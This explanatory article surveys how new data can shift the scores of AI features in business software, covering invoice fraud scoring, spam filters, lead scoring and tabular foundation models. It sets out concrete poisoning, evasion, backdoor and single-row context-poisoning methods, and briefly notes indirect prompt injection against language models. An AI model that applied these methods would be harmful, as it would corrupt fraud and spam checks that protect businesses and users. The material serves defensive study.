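# How new data can shift the scores and recommendations of AI features in business software

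## What is an embedded AI feature, and where does new data enter it?

An embedded AI feature is a machine-learning model inside a business application whose score, class, ranking or recommendation informs a decision. Mail programs use such models to filter spam, payment companies use them to block payments made with stolen cards, and recruiting software uses them to rank applicants. The model computes an output for each new case using parameters, which are numbers that an algorithm has fitted to past examples, rather than rules written by hand. Because the output depends on data, a decision can change even when no programmer has changed the code, for example after a clerk corrects a record or an outside company updates a database.

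The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The classification separates predictive AI, which assigns a class or a number to a case, from generative AI, which produces text or images. According to it, predictive systems still dominate industrial use. The two categories overlap in practice, since a company can also ask a large language model (a generative model of text) to return a score.

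### Score, threshold and decision

*Fraud scores explained*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, defines a fraud score as a number or category that estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. Software computes the score, often within milliseconds, and compares it with a decision threshold, the score at which the system switches from one outcome to another. The business using the software can often influence that threshold, so the same score can lead one shop to block a payment and another to accept it. In Radar, Stripe's fraud product, the threshold for blocking a payment depends on the merchant's risk setting, which the merchant can test on past payments, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. Payments of "elevated" risk go through by default, but merchants on some plans can use a queue for human review, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*.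 Some merchants can also write their own rules, such as reviewing every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 dollars, an example from Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*.

Some systems have two thresholds. By default, SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues count labeling a legitimate message "unsure" as nearly as bad as labeling it spam, because someone still has to check the "unsure" messages.

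Accounts software works the same way. Quadient's *How AI can help accounts payable teams detect and prevent fraud*, a vendor's blog post, describes systems that flag duplicate payments, changed payment details and new suppliers, then send the case to a person or block the payment themselves. Medius' *How much invoice fraud have you been able to detect and prevent?* describes a rival product that can withhold payment until checks on the invoice and the supplier are complete.

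Take, then, a feature that gives every supplier invoice a fraud score between 0 and 1, holds any invoice above 0.7 for a clerk to check, and pays the rest automatically. With invented weights and only three inputs (a real one would have many more), the score s might be

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1 + 1.8b + 0.6a − 0.1t

Here b is 1 if the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file, a is 1 if the amount is more than double what this supplier usually charges, and both are 0 otherwise. The supplier's age in years is t. Suppose a three-year-old supplier sends an invoice with an unusually large amount and a new bank account. Then z = −1 + 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 and s = 0.75, so the software holds the invoice. A score of 0.7 corresponds to z = 0.85, so lowering z by about 0.25 is enough to get this invoice paid.

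A wrongly held invoice goes to a clerk, who will probably correct the mistake. But a fraudulent invoice that scores 0.69 is paid in the next payment run, and quite possibly nobody looks at it until the real supplier asks for its money.

### Five places where new data enters

The weights in the formula come from past invoices, each with a label, which is the recorded answer "fraud" or "not fraud". Clerks write the labels when they close a review. Suppliers write the invoices, and that alone can be enough to distort the weights. Nelson and colleagues assumed attackers who could compose the body of an e-mail but whose messages would always enter the training set with the label "spam". Such attackers could still make SpamBayes useless with 1% of the training messages. Sometimes outsiders write labels too. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts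 by spammers between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". New records affect scores only after the next retraining (Nelson and colleagues give weekly as an example), when the new weights apply to every invoice. If enough invoices with changed accounts carry the label "not fraud", the weight on b might drop from 1.8 to 1.5. The held invoice would then have z = 0.8 and a score of 0.69, as would every other invoice like it.

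New reference data can change the very next prediction, without any retraining. The software sets b by looking up the supplier in the company's master file and comparing the account number there with the one on the invoice. Accounts staff can edit that file, and in some companies suppliers can too, through a self-service portal. Anyone who persuades a clerk to make an update can in effect edit it as well. If the new account number is already in the file when the invoice arrives, b is 0, z is −0.7 and the score is 0.33. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that companies with disorganised vendor records are more vulnerable to fraud attempts of all types, with or without AI. In other designs, the reference data are labelled example rows, or stored documents that the software fetches and adds to the model's context. The context is the material a model reads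 when it makes a prediction, and fetching documents for it is called retrieval.

The item being scored is new data, and the person who wrote it has the most to gain from the result. The effect is immediate and, at first, limited to that item. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies of attacks on models that work on rows and columns, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fraud model that passes a fraudulent transaction once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. They also stress how much an attacker cannot change. Some fields, such as date of birth, are fixed, others accept only certain values, and totals have to add up. The invoice fraudster has to keep the new bank account, because the fraud depends on it, and cannot change the supplier's age, which comes from elsewhere. But the fraudster can split the bill in two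 so that neither half looks large. Then a is 0, z is 0.5, and each half scores 0.62.

Stored memory and preferences can change the decision without changing the score. When a merchant adds a payment to Stripe's allow list, Radar stops blocking later attempts with the same payment method or e-mail address. In accounts software, the equivalent is a button marked "trust this supplier". After one click, the invoice still scores 0.75, but the software pays it and the supplier's later invoices until somebody deletes the entry. Reviewers and administrators normally control these entries. If a feature's language model can save notes between sessions, the text it reads can also influence those notes.

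The last way new data enters is through feeds, which supply input values from outside, such as the supplier's age. That number may come from a company register, through a data vendor and a piece of software that an engineer wrote years ago. Any of these sources can change the number, and the accounts department may not know what they are. The output changes at the next hourly or nightly refresh for every supplier whose value has changed. If the feed gives the supplier's age as six years when the correct age is three, the invoice's score drops to 0.69.

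The same data can enter at more than one of these points. An invoice that the software pays today, and that nobody disputes, may become a "not fraud" record in next month's training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe an industrial example in which the feed is also the training set. Operators often retrain attack detectors for control systems on data from normal operation, to keep up with changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can make the detector miss the real attack later.

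### Poisoning, injection, evasion and mistakes

Data poisoning means placing or altering data that a model learns from or consults, so that its later outputs change. By this definition, an accomplice who mislabels invoices and one who plants an account number in the master file are both poisoning the feature. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks at the training stage and classify tampering with a retrieval database as indirect prompt injection, so the same attack can have different names in different documents.

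Indirect prompt injection is text in outside content that a language model treats as an instruction or that otherwise steers its task. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the outside data as a single stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that an outsider has typed into a data field. A third party plants the text, and the victim is often the person who uses the feature. A language model that reads an invoice as a document is exposed to such instructions, while the formula with three inputs is immune because it cannot read sentences.

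Evasion means disguising an item without changing the model or its context, as with the split invoice. Bursztein gives an example from Gmail, which at one time displayed only the last of several copies of the same attachment part. A spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names, so that the filter would find them but the recipient would not see them. Hidden text in an invoice could count as evasion or injection, depending on the system that reads it. It acts as a disguise against a filter that counts words, but a language model may follow it as an instruction.

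None of these routes needs an attacker. Suppose the register feed starts to send ages in months. The three-year-old supplier now has t = 36, so z falls to −2.2 and the score to 0.10. Vassilev and colleagues put such flaws outside their scope, which makes sense for a taxonomy of attacks but is less helpful to the person who runs the software, who sees the odd score first and may never learn the reason. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that training data and later data come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes how this assumption can fail both by accident and by attack. Real sources often drift on their own, and an attacker with some control over the data can break the assumption on purpose. The practical difference is that the months error affects every supplier in the feed, whoever benefits, while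 an attacker looks for a single input where a small change is useful to them, and tries another if someone blocks the first.

### Three axes, and the NIST taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, an extension of the scheme in their earlier paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

- Influence: a causative attack uses control over training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the model already makes.
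- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter (a missed threat, or false negative), and an availability attack gets harmless things blocked (a false alarm, or false positive).
- Specificity: the attack is targeted at a particular item or indiscriminate across a broad class.

Barreno and colleagues treat each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum, but taking two options on each gives eight classes of attack. If a fraudster wants one forged invoice paid next month and first sends harmless look-alikes for the model to train on, that is a causative, targeted integrity attack. A company that wants a competitor's invoices to get stuck could send crude fakes full of the competitor's product names, so that the genuine invoices score high after retraining. That is a causative, targeted availability attack. Nelson and colleagues describe a similar attack on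 e-mail, in which a contractor trains a client's spam filter to block rival bids. Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component are uncommon. Barreno and colleagues suspect that someone who wants disruption but has no access to training will find easier ways to cause it.

The influence axis can also be described formally as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns training data X into a model f = H(X). The attacker chooses how to generate E, the cases on which f will run. The defender's loss is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all cases x in E, where C is the penalty for answering f(x) when the true answer is y. The attacker controls only E in an exploratory game, but in a causative game also influences X and therefore f.

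In the current edition of their taxonomy (March 2025), Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing. They keep availability and integrity as goals and add privacy compromise and, for generative systems, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that the owner has placed on a model. They replace the old influence axis with a split between training-time and deployment-time attacks, and list more specific capabilities under it. One of these, "label limit", covers attackers who can supply training examples but cannot choose the labels, like the spammers in the SpamBayes experiments.

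Barreno and colleagues define "availability" and "integrity" differently from Vassilev and colleagues. Barreno and colleagues would class a competitor's wrongly held invoice as an availability violation because it is a false alarm. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "availability" for attacks that disrupt the service as a whole, and they class targeted poisoning as an integrity violation whether it causes a false alarm or a missed detection.

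The five entry points fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Where the data enters | Influence axis | Nearest NIST capability | Nearest NIST attack class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled records | Causative | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| Reference rows or documents | Exploratory | Resource control (generative systems only) | Indirect prompt injection |
| The item itself | Exploratory | Testing data control, or resource control if a language model reads the text | Evasion, or indirect prompt injection |
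| Memory and preferences | Exploratory | None specific | None specific |
| Feeds | Exploratory, or causative if the values go into retraining | Testing data control | Evasion |

Reference data fits neither scheme well. A planted account number in the master file never touches training, so under the 2010 definition it is exploratory, like the split invoice. Yet it behaves much more like poisoning, because it stays in place and changes the scores of invoices that the attacker did not write. Resource control, the ability to alter documents or other material that a model consults while running, describes the case well, but Vassilev and colleagues list it only for generative systems, and the invoice formula is predictive. Stored preferences fit even less well. Vassilev and colleagues mention that an AI agent (a program that lets a model take actions with tools) may have memory, but their index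 of attacks has no entry for it.

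## How do new records change a model that is retrained on them?

In the invoice example, retraining forms a loop. Clerks label the invoices that the software holds. Normally, the ones it pays count as "not fraud" unless the real supplier complains in time. At the next retraining, the algorithm fits new weights to all these records, and those weights then determine which invoices the clerks see.

A model's mistakes can become its training data. If the model misses a forged invoice, similar forgeries will probably get slightly lower fraud scores after the next retraining. Honest errors enter the training data the same way. In 2022, bad data from a customer damaged the advertising models of Unity, a games-software company.

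### Retraining schedules in sales software

Lead scoring, a common feature of sales software, estimates how likely a potential customer (a "lead") is to be worth pursuing. Microsoft's Sales Hub app by default retrains its scoring model every 15 days on the company's latest leads, according to the app's documentation. It publishes the new model automatically if its accuracy is at least 95% of the current model's, or if the current model is more than three months old. Otherwise it keeps the current model. A new lead gets its score within five minutes, according to Microsoft's *Lead management FAQs*, so a newly published model affects incoming leads almost at once.

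The 95% rule allows for ordinary variation between retrainings, but it compares each model only with the one before it. If the active model is 80% accurate, a new one with 76% passes, and after that models with about 72% and then 69% could pass too. Once the current model is three months old, the documentation lists no accuracy condition. Administrators can turn automatic retraining off or go back to an earlier version, but only if they notice the problem. If someone has distorted the scores of only one kind of lead, overall accuracy may hardly change.

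Demandbase, whose software scores companies as prospective customers, retrains far less often, by default every six months, according to its *Retrain Qualification Scores*. A planted record may therefore have no effect for nearly six months, and the resulting model may then stay in use for another six. Frequent retraining gives an attacker more attempts, but it also replaces a bad model sooner if someone has removed the bad records.

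### How planted messages change a word's score

The spam filter SpamBayes is old and simple, and its arithmetic can be followed by hand. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the filter gives each word w a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. If the training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, the score is the share of messages containing w that are spam.

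Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 5/105, or about 0.05. An attacker now sends 101 messages that contain the word, and they enter the training set with the label "spam". N_S rises to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 106, so

P(w) = (5,000 × 106) / (5,000 × 106 + 5,101 × 100) ≈ 0.51

The same 101 messages have very different effects on different words:

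| Training messages that contain the word at first | Do the planted messages contain it? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legitimate, 50 spam | Yes | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| 100 legitimate, 5 spam | Yes | 0.048 | 0.51 |
| 20 legitimate, 1 spam | Yes | 0.048 | 0.83 |
| 100 legitimate, 5 spam | No | 0.048 | 0.047 |

The scores of rare words change the most because earlier records contain little evidence about them to outweigh the planted messages. Rare words are often the informative ones, such as the name of a supplier or a project.

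SpamBayes then smooths each score by mixing it with a prior value x:

f(w) = (s × x + N(w) × P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the prior. Smoothing mainly affects words that appear in few training messages. After the attack, every word in the table has appeared in at least 100 messages, so smoothing changes little unless s is large.

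To score a whole message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. The word that rose to 0.51 therefore drops out of the calculation and no longer counts in the message's favour, while the word that rose to 0.83 now counts against it. The filter combines the n remaining words with a statistical method due to Ronald Fisher:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

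S is the same as H but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Suppose a short message has ten informative words. Before the attack, five of them each appeared in 100 legitimate messages and the other five each appeared in 20. If we ignore smoothing, the message's score before the attack is almost exactly 0. Afterwards, only the five rarer words still count, H is about 0.998, S is about 0.056 and the message scores 0.97, which is above the default spam threshold of 0.9. A real message has more words, and some are in the headers, which Nelson and colleagues assumed the attacker could not write freely. Those words would hold the score down.

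### Dictionary and focused attacks

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on a public collection of about 92,000 messages, based on the e-mail archive of the energy company Enron. In the SpamBayes filter, adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words in it, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. An attacker who wants to disable the filter therefore does the most damage by including every word that the victim's correspondents might use. For this "dictionary attack", the researchers tried a list of 98,568 English dictionary words, and also the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet (a network of online discussion groups), which include slang and common misspellings.

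The Usenet list did more damage, causing the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 101 attack messages were added to a training set of 10,000. The often repeated figure of 1% comes from this experiment, but it refers to the share of messages and understates the attack because the messages were long. With 204 attack messages, the planted mail contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. A limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

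In the focused attack, the attacker guesses words that a particular message is likely to contain and sends spam full of them. A contractor might use this attack against a rival's bid, and because bids often follow a template, their words would be easier to guess. In a test with 20 target messages, 300 attack messages and an original training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

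One of the two defences the same researchers tried, Reject On Negative Impact, trains small versions of the filter with and without a candidate message, and discards the message if it causes too many errors on other mail. On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. The defence could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused attack damages the handling of a future message, which is not in the test mail. Each trial used only 20 training messages and 50 test messages.

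The other defence changes the score thresholds used to classify mail. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues scored half of the training mail with a filter trained on the other half, and used the results to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, the filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the training set, the filter classified almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the recipient to sort it by hand.

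### When users or other software supply the labels

The labels in the SpamBayes experiments were correct, since the attack messages were spam. Outsiders can also use feedback buttons to supply false labels. The spammers' false "not spam" reports to Gmail are among the few documented attempts to do this to a system in daily use. Bursztein gives no figures for how much spam got through as a result. Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so a shift in one classifier may not change what reaches the inbox.

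Attackers also use feedback to get good content penalised. Bursztein cites a group of 4chan forum users who left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app in 2017 to lower its ranking. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to training, and never letting complaints trigger a penalty without other evidence. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it, because attackers sometimes boost innocent content to hide their involvement.

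*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical travel-booking agent that learns from user ratings which flight providers people prefer. An attacker submits ratings that gradually shift the agent's choices towards the results the attacker wants. A sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region would be a warning sign, though a patient attacker would presumably spread the ratings out.

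Sometimes the labels come from other software. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested the risks of this by attacking its own mail model, DeepQuarantine. The model reads technical headers and delays suspicious messages until Kaspersky's other filters have had time to update. It is trained on the verdicts of the wider anti-spam system, which also examines the body of the message. An attacker can therefore copy a chosen company's header style and put obvious spam in the body. The anti-spam system correctly labels the message as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the victim's headers with spam.

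Kaspersky's researchers added between 0.1% and 10% of such messages to the data. Above about 5%, the model strongly tended to quarantine the victim's real mail. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would require more than 5 million added messages, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. The researchers then marked the added messages with a timestamp in the message identifier that matched the model's release date. With this marker, 0.1% was enough, which would be 100,000 messages in a training set of the same size. This is a backdoor attack, in which the model learns to give a chosen answer when the marker is present.

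Precision (the share of messages marked as spam that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) barely changed in any of the tests. One likely reason is that the researchers put the same proportion of planted messages in the test data as in the training data, as would happen in practice, since both sets come from the same stream. A model that has learned to label the planted messages as spam therefore gets them right in the test, and the victim's genuine mail is too small a part of the total to affect the averages.

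Comparing how the old and new models scored legitimate mail revealed the attacks that took effect immediately. It missed a version that used a timestamp one year in the future, because none of the test mail carried that date. Running the two models side by side for a few weeks would miss it for the same reason. However, Kaspersky was attacking its own product and knew which headers the model uses and where its labels come from. An outsider would have to work out both, though Kaspersky concluded that attackers would not need to be data scientists.

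### Gradual poisoning

An attacker who can contribute records to several rounds of retraining can change a decision with only a small effect in each round. Suppose the attacker can lower the invoice model's weight on a changed bank account by 0.1 each time. The invoice that scored 0.75 would score 0.73 after one retraining, 0.71 after two and 0.69 after three, and the software would then pay it. A company that compares each model only with the previous one would find three small changes, each of which could be ordinary variation.

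Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) called gradually shifting a detector of abnormal network traffic over repeated retraining a "boiling frog" attack. *BEBP* (2018) describes a related method against intrusion detectors, which classify network activity as normal or abnormal. The attacker adds examples that the current model just barely accepts as normal. After retraining, the model accepts slightly more abnormal activity, so the next batch of examples can be more abnormal too.

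*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, summarises a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues that measured this process. The model's error rate was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. Almost all of the increase came in the last five rounds, so someone who checked only the first ten would have seen almost nothing wrong.

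Zeng and colleagues argue that the method would transfer to fraud and credit models, but their experiment used artificial data with only two dimensions. It also relied on online fine-tuning, where each round starts from the previous round's parameters. If a company instead retrains its model from scratch on recent records, old poisoned records no longer affect it, except where they have already influenced later labels. The retraining schedule also determines how long fifteen rounds take, which is 15 weeks with weekly retraining, more than seven months with Microsoft's lead scoring and over seven years with Demandbase's default.

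*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes how an attacker can plan a sudden collapse in a model's performance. Over a long period, the attacker supplies data that keep accuracy within a normal range but make the model more sensitive to one final batch. When that batch arrives, performance breaks down before anyone monitoring accuracy can stop the training. But calculating the preparatory data requires derivatives of the model's training process, so this attacker needs far more knowledge than a spammer or an invoice fraudster is likely to have.

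### Experiments on fraud and credit models

The invoice formula is a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write the attacker's problem as follows:

maximise L(D, β*) over the planted records P, where β* minimises L(D ∪ P, β) + λ‖β‖²

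D is the clean training data, L measures the total error, β is the list of weights, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The company unknowingly fits β* to a mixture of clean and planted records. The attacker plants a fixed number of records, with labels set in advance, and chooses their contents to make β* perform as badly as possible on the clean ones. To solve the problem as written, the attacker has to know the clean training data. The resulting attacks made predictions worse on most of the eight datasets. It remained difficult to prove that any attack was the worst possible, so a company cannot easily calculate the most damage that, say, 50 bad records could do to its model.

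A simpler attack swaps labels at random. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on a million insurance claims. They report that swapping 5% of the labels reduced the share of fraudulent claims the model caught from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues repeat this result in their survey as confirmation that random label flipping can severely impair a financial model.

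However, the drop from 88% to 47% in the share of frauds caught is weak evidence, because the published figures are inconsistent and the paper does not explain who could have changed the labels. Kure and colleagues also report an accuracy of 74.5% and a false positive rate of 2.8% after the attack. With 47% of frauds caught, both numbers can be right only if about 45% of the claims were fraudulent, but the clean model's figures imply about 20%. A 45% fraud rate would also mean that around 93% of the poisoned model's fraud alerts were correct, whereas the paper gives 38%.

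Random forests withstood much more mislabeling on a different kind of data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels on a standard set of handwritten digits, and the random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. Logistic regression lost about 7 points at the same rate of flipping. Digits may be a poor guide to fraud, though, because each digit is about equally common and fraud is rare. If 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent and 5% of the labels in each group are swapped, roughly 48 honest claims are labeled "fraud", along with 47 or 48 real frauds, so about half of the fraud examples are wrong. A large effect from 5% is therefore plausible, though the insurance experiment does not establish it.

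Backdoors need less data. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) first trained a substitute model and used it to find a small pattern of changes that they could add to any row of a table. They added the pattern to some training rows and gave those rows the label they wanted. On a public set of 284,807 card transactions, with 1% of the rows poisoned this way, the trained models labelled between 99.7% and 99.99% of transactions with the pattern as "fraud", depending on the model. Accuracy on transactions without the pattern stayed above 99.9%. The attack also worked on XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, with a pattern designed on another type of model.

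A thief would want the model to label fraudulent payments as legitimate. Tajalli and colleagues also tested this attack and report success rates of about 99.9%, but that is weak evidence that it works. In their dataset, 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate, so a model that called everything legitimate would score almost as well without any attack. Their convincing result is that a backdoor can get honest payments blocked, which would interest a saboteur or a competitor more than a thief. That attack would also be easy to notice. Labelling an extra 1% of the rows as fraud when only 0.2% really are makes the number of fraud labels about six times as large, which anyone who counted the labels before training would see.

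Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how many training labels a loan applicant would have to change to get their application approved. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so they calculated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, they added many copies of the applicant's record to the training data, all labelled with the desired outcome, and fitted a model. They then counted the original records that the model misclassified. These are the records whose labels the applicant would change.

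On a set of 11,200 loan records, the upper limit on the minimum number of label changes needed averaged 3,548, just under a third of the total. Retraining with those changes gave the desired decision 93% of the time. The lower limit averaged only 111 records, or 1%, so the true minimum could be much smaller than a third. On census data about income, the upper limit was about 3% of the records, but those changes produced the desired result in only a third of cases. Changing a linear model's decision on a single loan without a backdoor pattern therefore seems to require relabeling many records, though the gap between the limits is too wide to be sure.

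### Who could actually change the records?

Most of these experiments assume access that an outside fraudster would not have. Tajalli and colleagues assume the attacker has the entire training set. The loan applicant would need to alter hundreds or thousands of labels in the lender's records, and anyone able to do that could perhaps approve the loan directly. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists people who might change labels, including an employee of a data provider, an intruder in a labelling tool, and crowd workers paid to label examples. Companies that buy labelled data or outsource labelling are the most exposed to these people.

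*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes the limits on an ordinary card fraudster. The paper is about evasion, but these limits also apply to poisoning. The fraudster has few cards, and banks block them over time. The bank's model also uses totals and averages over earlier transactions. The fraudster can test an idea only by making a real transaction, which the system scores like any other. Under these conditions, planting thousands of carefully designed records would be slow and costly.

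Some labels are easier for a fraudster to obtain. If they make unusual payments with their own card and never dispute them, each payment will usually be labeled "not fraud". With enough of these payments, the model may learn to treat that kind of payment as normal. None of the fraud and credit experiments above tests this method, although it requires no access to the bank's systems.

Malware research comes closer to testing what an outsider can do. Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus services that accept files from the public. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), the attacker can only submit modified files to such a service and observe the labels it assigns, and knows nothing about the detectors later trained on them. In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), the attacker repackages a harmless Android app so that antivirus software labels the copies malicious.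 A malware detector trained on those copies may then flag the original app too. In some configurations, five copies were enough. A bank that trains on fraud labels from a shared industry service would also depend on outside labels, but its attackers would have to create payments or accounts rather than upload files.

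## How can a single record change a prediction without retraining?

Planted training records have no effect until the next retraining. But some newer models read a company's labelled records when they make a prediction, so a row added at 10:00 can change a score at 10:01. A language model that looks up stored documents is similarly exposed, because its next answer depends on what the search finds.

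### Models that read the table as they predict

A tabular foundation model predicts the label of a new row from labelled rows that it receives at the same time. The labelled rows are its context, and the new row is the query row. For the invoice feature, the context could be a table of closed cases, each with the invoice's details and the label "fraud" or "not fraud". The query row would be the invoice that has just arrived, with its label blank.

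A conventional model works in two steps:

w = fit(D), then s = f(x, w)

Here D is the labelled table, w is the list of weights, x is the new row and s is its score. With a tabular foundation model, the customer's software runs only one step:

s = F(x, D)

F has weights too, but its developer fixed them in advance, and the customer's table does not change them. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* compares the method to how a large language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The predictions come from a single forward pass, or one run of the data through the network.

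Developers train these models mostly on synthetic tables, which they generate from random systems of cause and effect. According to Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, the result approximates what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The label is y, and θ is a process that could have produced the table D. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit D better. It treats every row of D as a real observation, even if someone made it up.

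### Which platforms run them

SAP, whose software many large companies use for accounting and purchasing, completed its purchase of Prior Labs, which developed a model called TabPFN, in July 2026. Customers have had access to a version of TabPFN since September. *TabPFN-3.5 Plus Now Available in SAP AI Core* (SAP, 2026) lists supplier risk and payment delays among the things the model can predict. SAP also has its own family of models, SAP-RPT. In SAP's tutorial, the user sends a table of payments in which some rows have a known risk score and others have a placeholder, which the model fills in. The tutorial recommends 1,000 to 2,000 randomly chosen rows of context for most business uses. At its October developer conference, SAP (2026) presented its latest tabular model as one of the tools for building AI agents.

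Google offers a preview of its model TabFM in the data warehouse BigQuery. Google Cloud's *The AI.PREDICT function* describes a database command that takes a labelled and an unlabelled table and returns a predicted label and its probability for each unlabelled row. The preview allows up to 20 input columns and 10 classes. Sethi and Cheng (2026), in *Introducing TabFM in BigQuery*, mention fraud scoring as a typical task for predictive models and recommend TabFM for data that change frequently. Kumo automates more of the process. When a user submits a query, its model retrieves records from the customer's database and builds the labelled examples from them. According to Kumo's description of its real-time service, the model can also read tables directly in Snowflake, another data warehouse.

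The same model can be more or less exposed to planted rows depending on how a company supplies the context. Alparslan calls a context "frozen" if the operator fixes it once and uses it for all later predictions. A planted row must then be in the context before the operator fixes it, much as it would have to be in a training set before training. A "live" context comes from a table that people or programs keep writing to, so a new row counts in the next prediction. The spreadsheet in the SAP tutorial is frozen until the user prepares another one. A BigQuery command that names the table of closed invoices would normally read whatever the table contains when the command runs.

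### One copied row with the wrong label

Alparslan tested a very simple attack on this design. The attacker wants the model to give one row, the target, the wrong label, so they put an exact copy of it into the context with that label. The experiment used two models, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, on 30 public datasets with numerical columns and two possible labels. Both models performed well on all 30 without an attack. The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows, and the attack replaced one to five of them, chosen at random, with copies of the target. Alparslan counted only the targets that a model had classified correctly before the attack, about 1,300 of 1,480 for each model.

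Each attack had a control run to check whether the mere presence of a copy disturbed the models. In the control run, the same copies replaced the same rows but had the true label. Across the whole experiment, the control runs changed only one correct prediction. A single correctly labelled copy also fixed most of the predictions that had been wrong, 79% of them for TabICL and 84% for TabPFN.

With the wrong label, one copy flipped 53% of the correct predictions for TabICL and 65% for TabPFN. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned tables. The table gives the average share of correct predictions that flipped:

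| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The averages combine datasets with very different results. On the "credit" dataset, a single copy flipped only 3% of TabICL's correct predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, although three copies flipped 90% and 73%. On the card transactions that Tajalli and colleagues used for their backdoor, one copy flipped 55% of TabICL's correct predictions and 63% of TabPFN's, and three copies flipped all of them for both models. That test used 30 targets, only five of them from the rare class.

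A company that monitored overall performance would notice very little. The study measured performance on the other test rows by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset.

The random forest's result differs from that of the experiment on handwritten digits, where flipping 20% of the labels hardly affected the same kind of model, because those flips were random and these copies match the target exactly. In this study, the algorithm built each of the forest's 100 trees from a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement. For a table of n rows, a given row appears in such a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63%. Each tree keeps splitting its data until every group has a single label. The target has the same values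 as the planted row, so a majority of the trees, about 63 of the 100, place it in the planted row's group and give it the wrong label.

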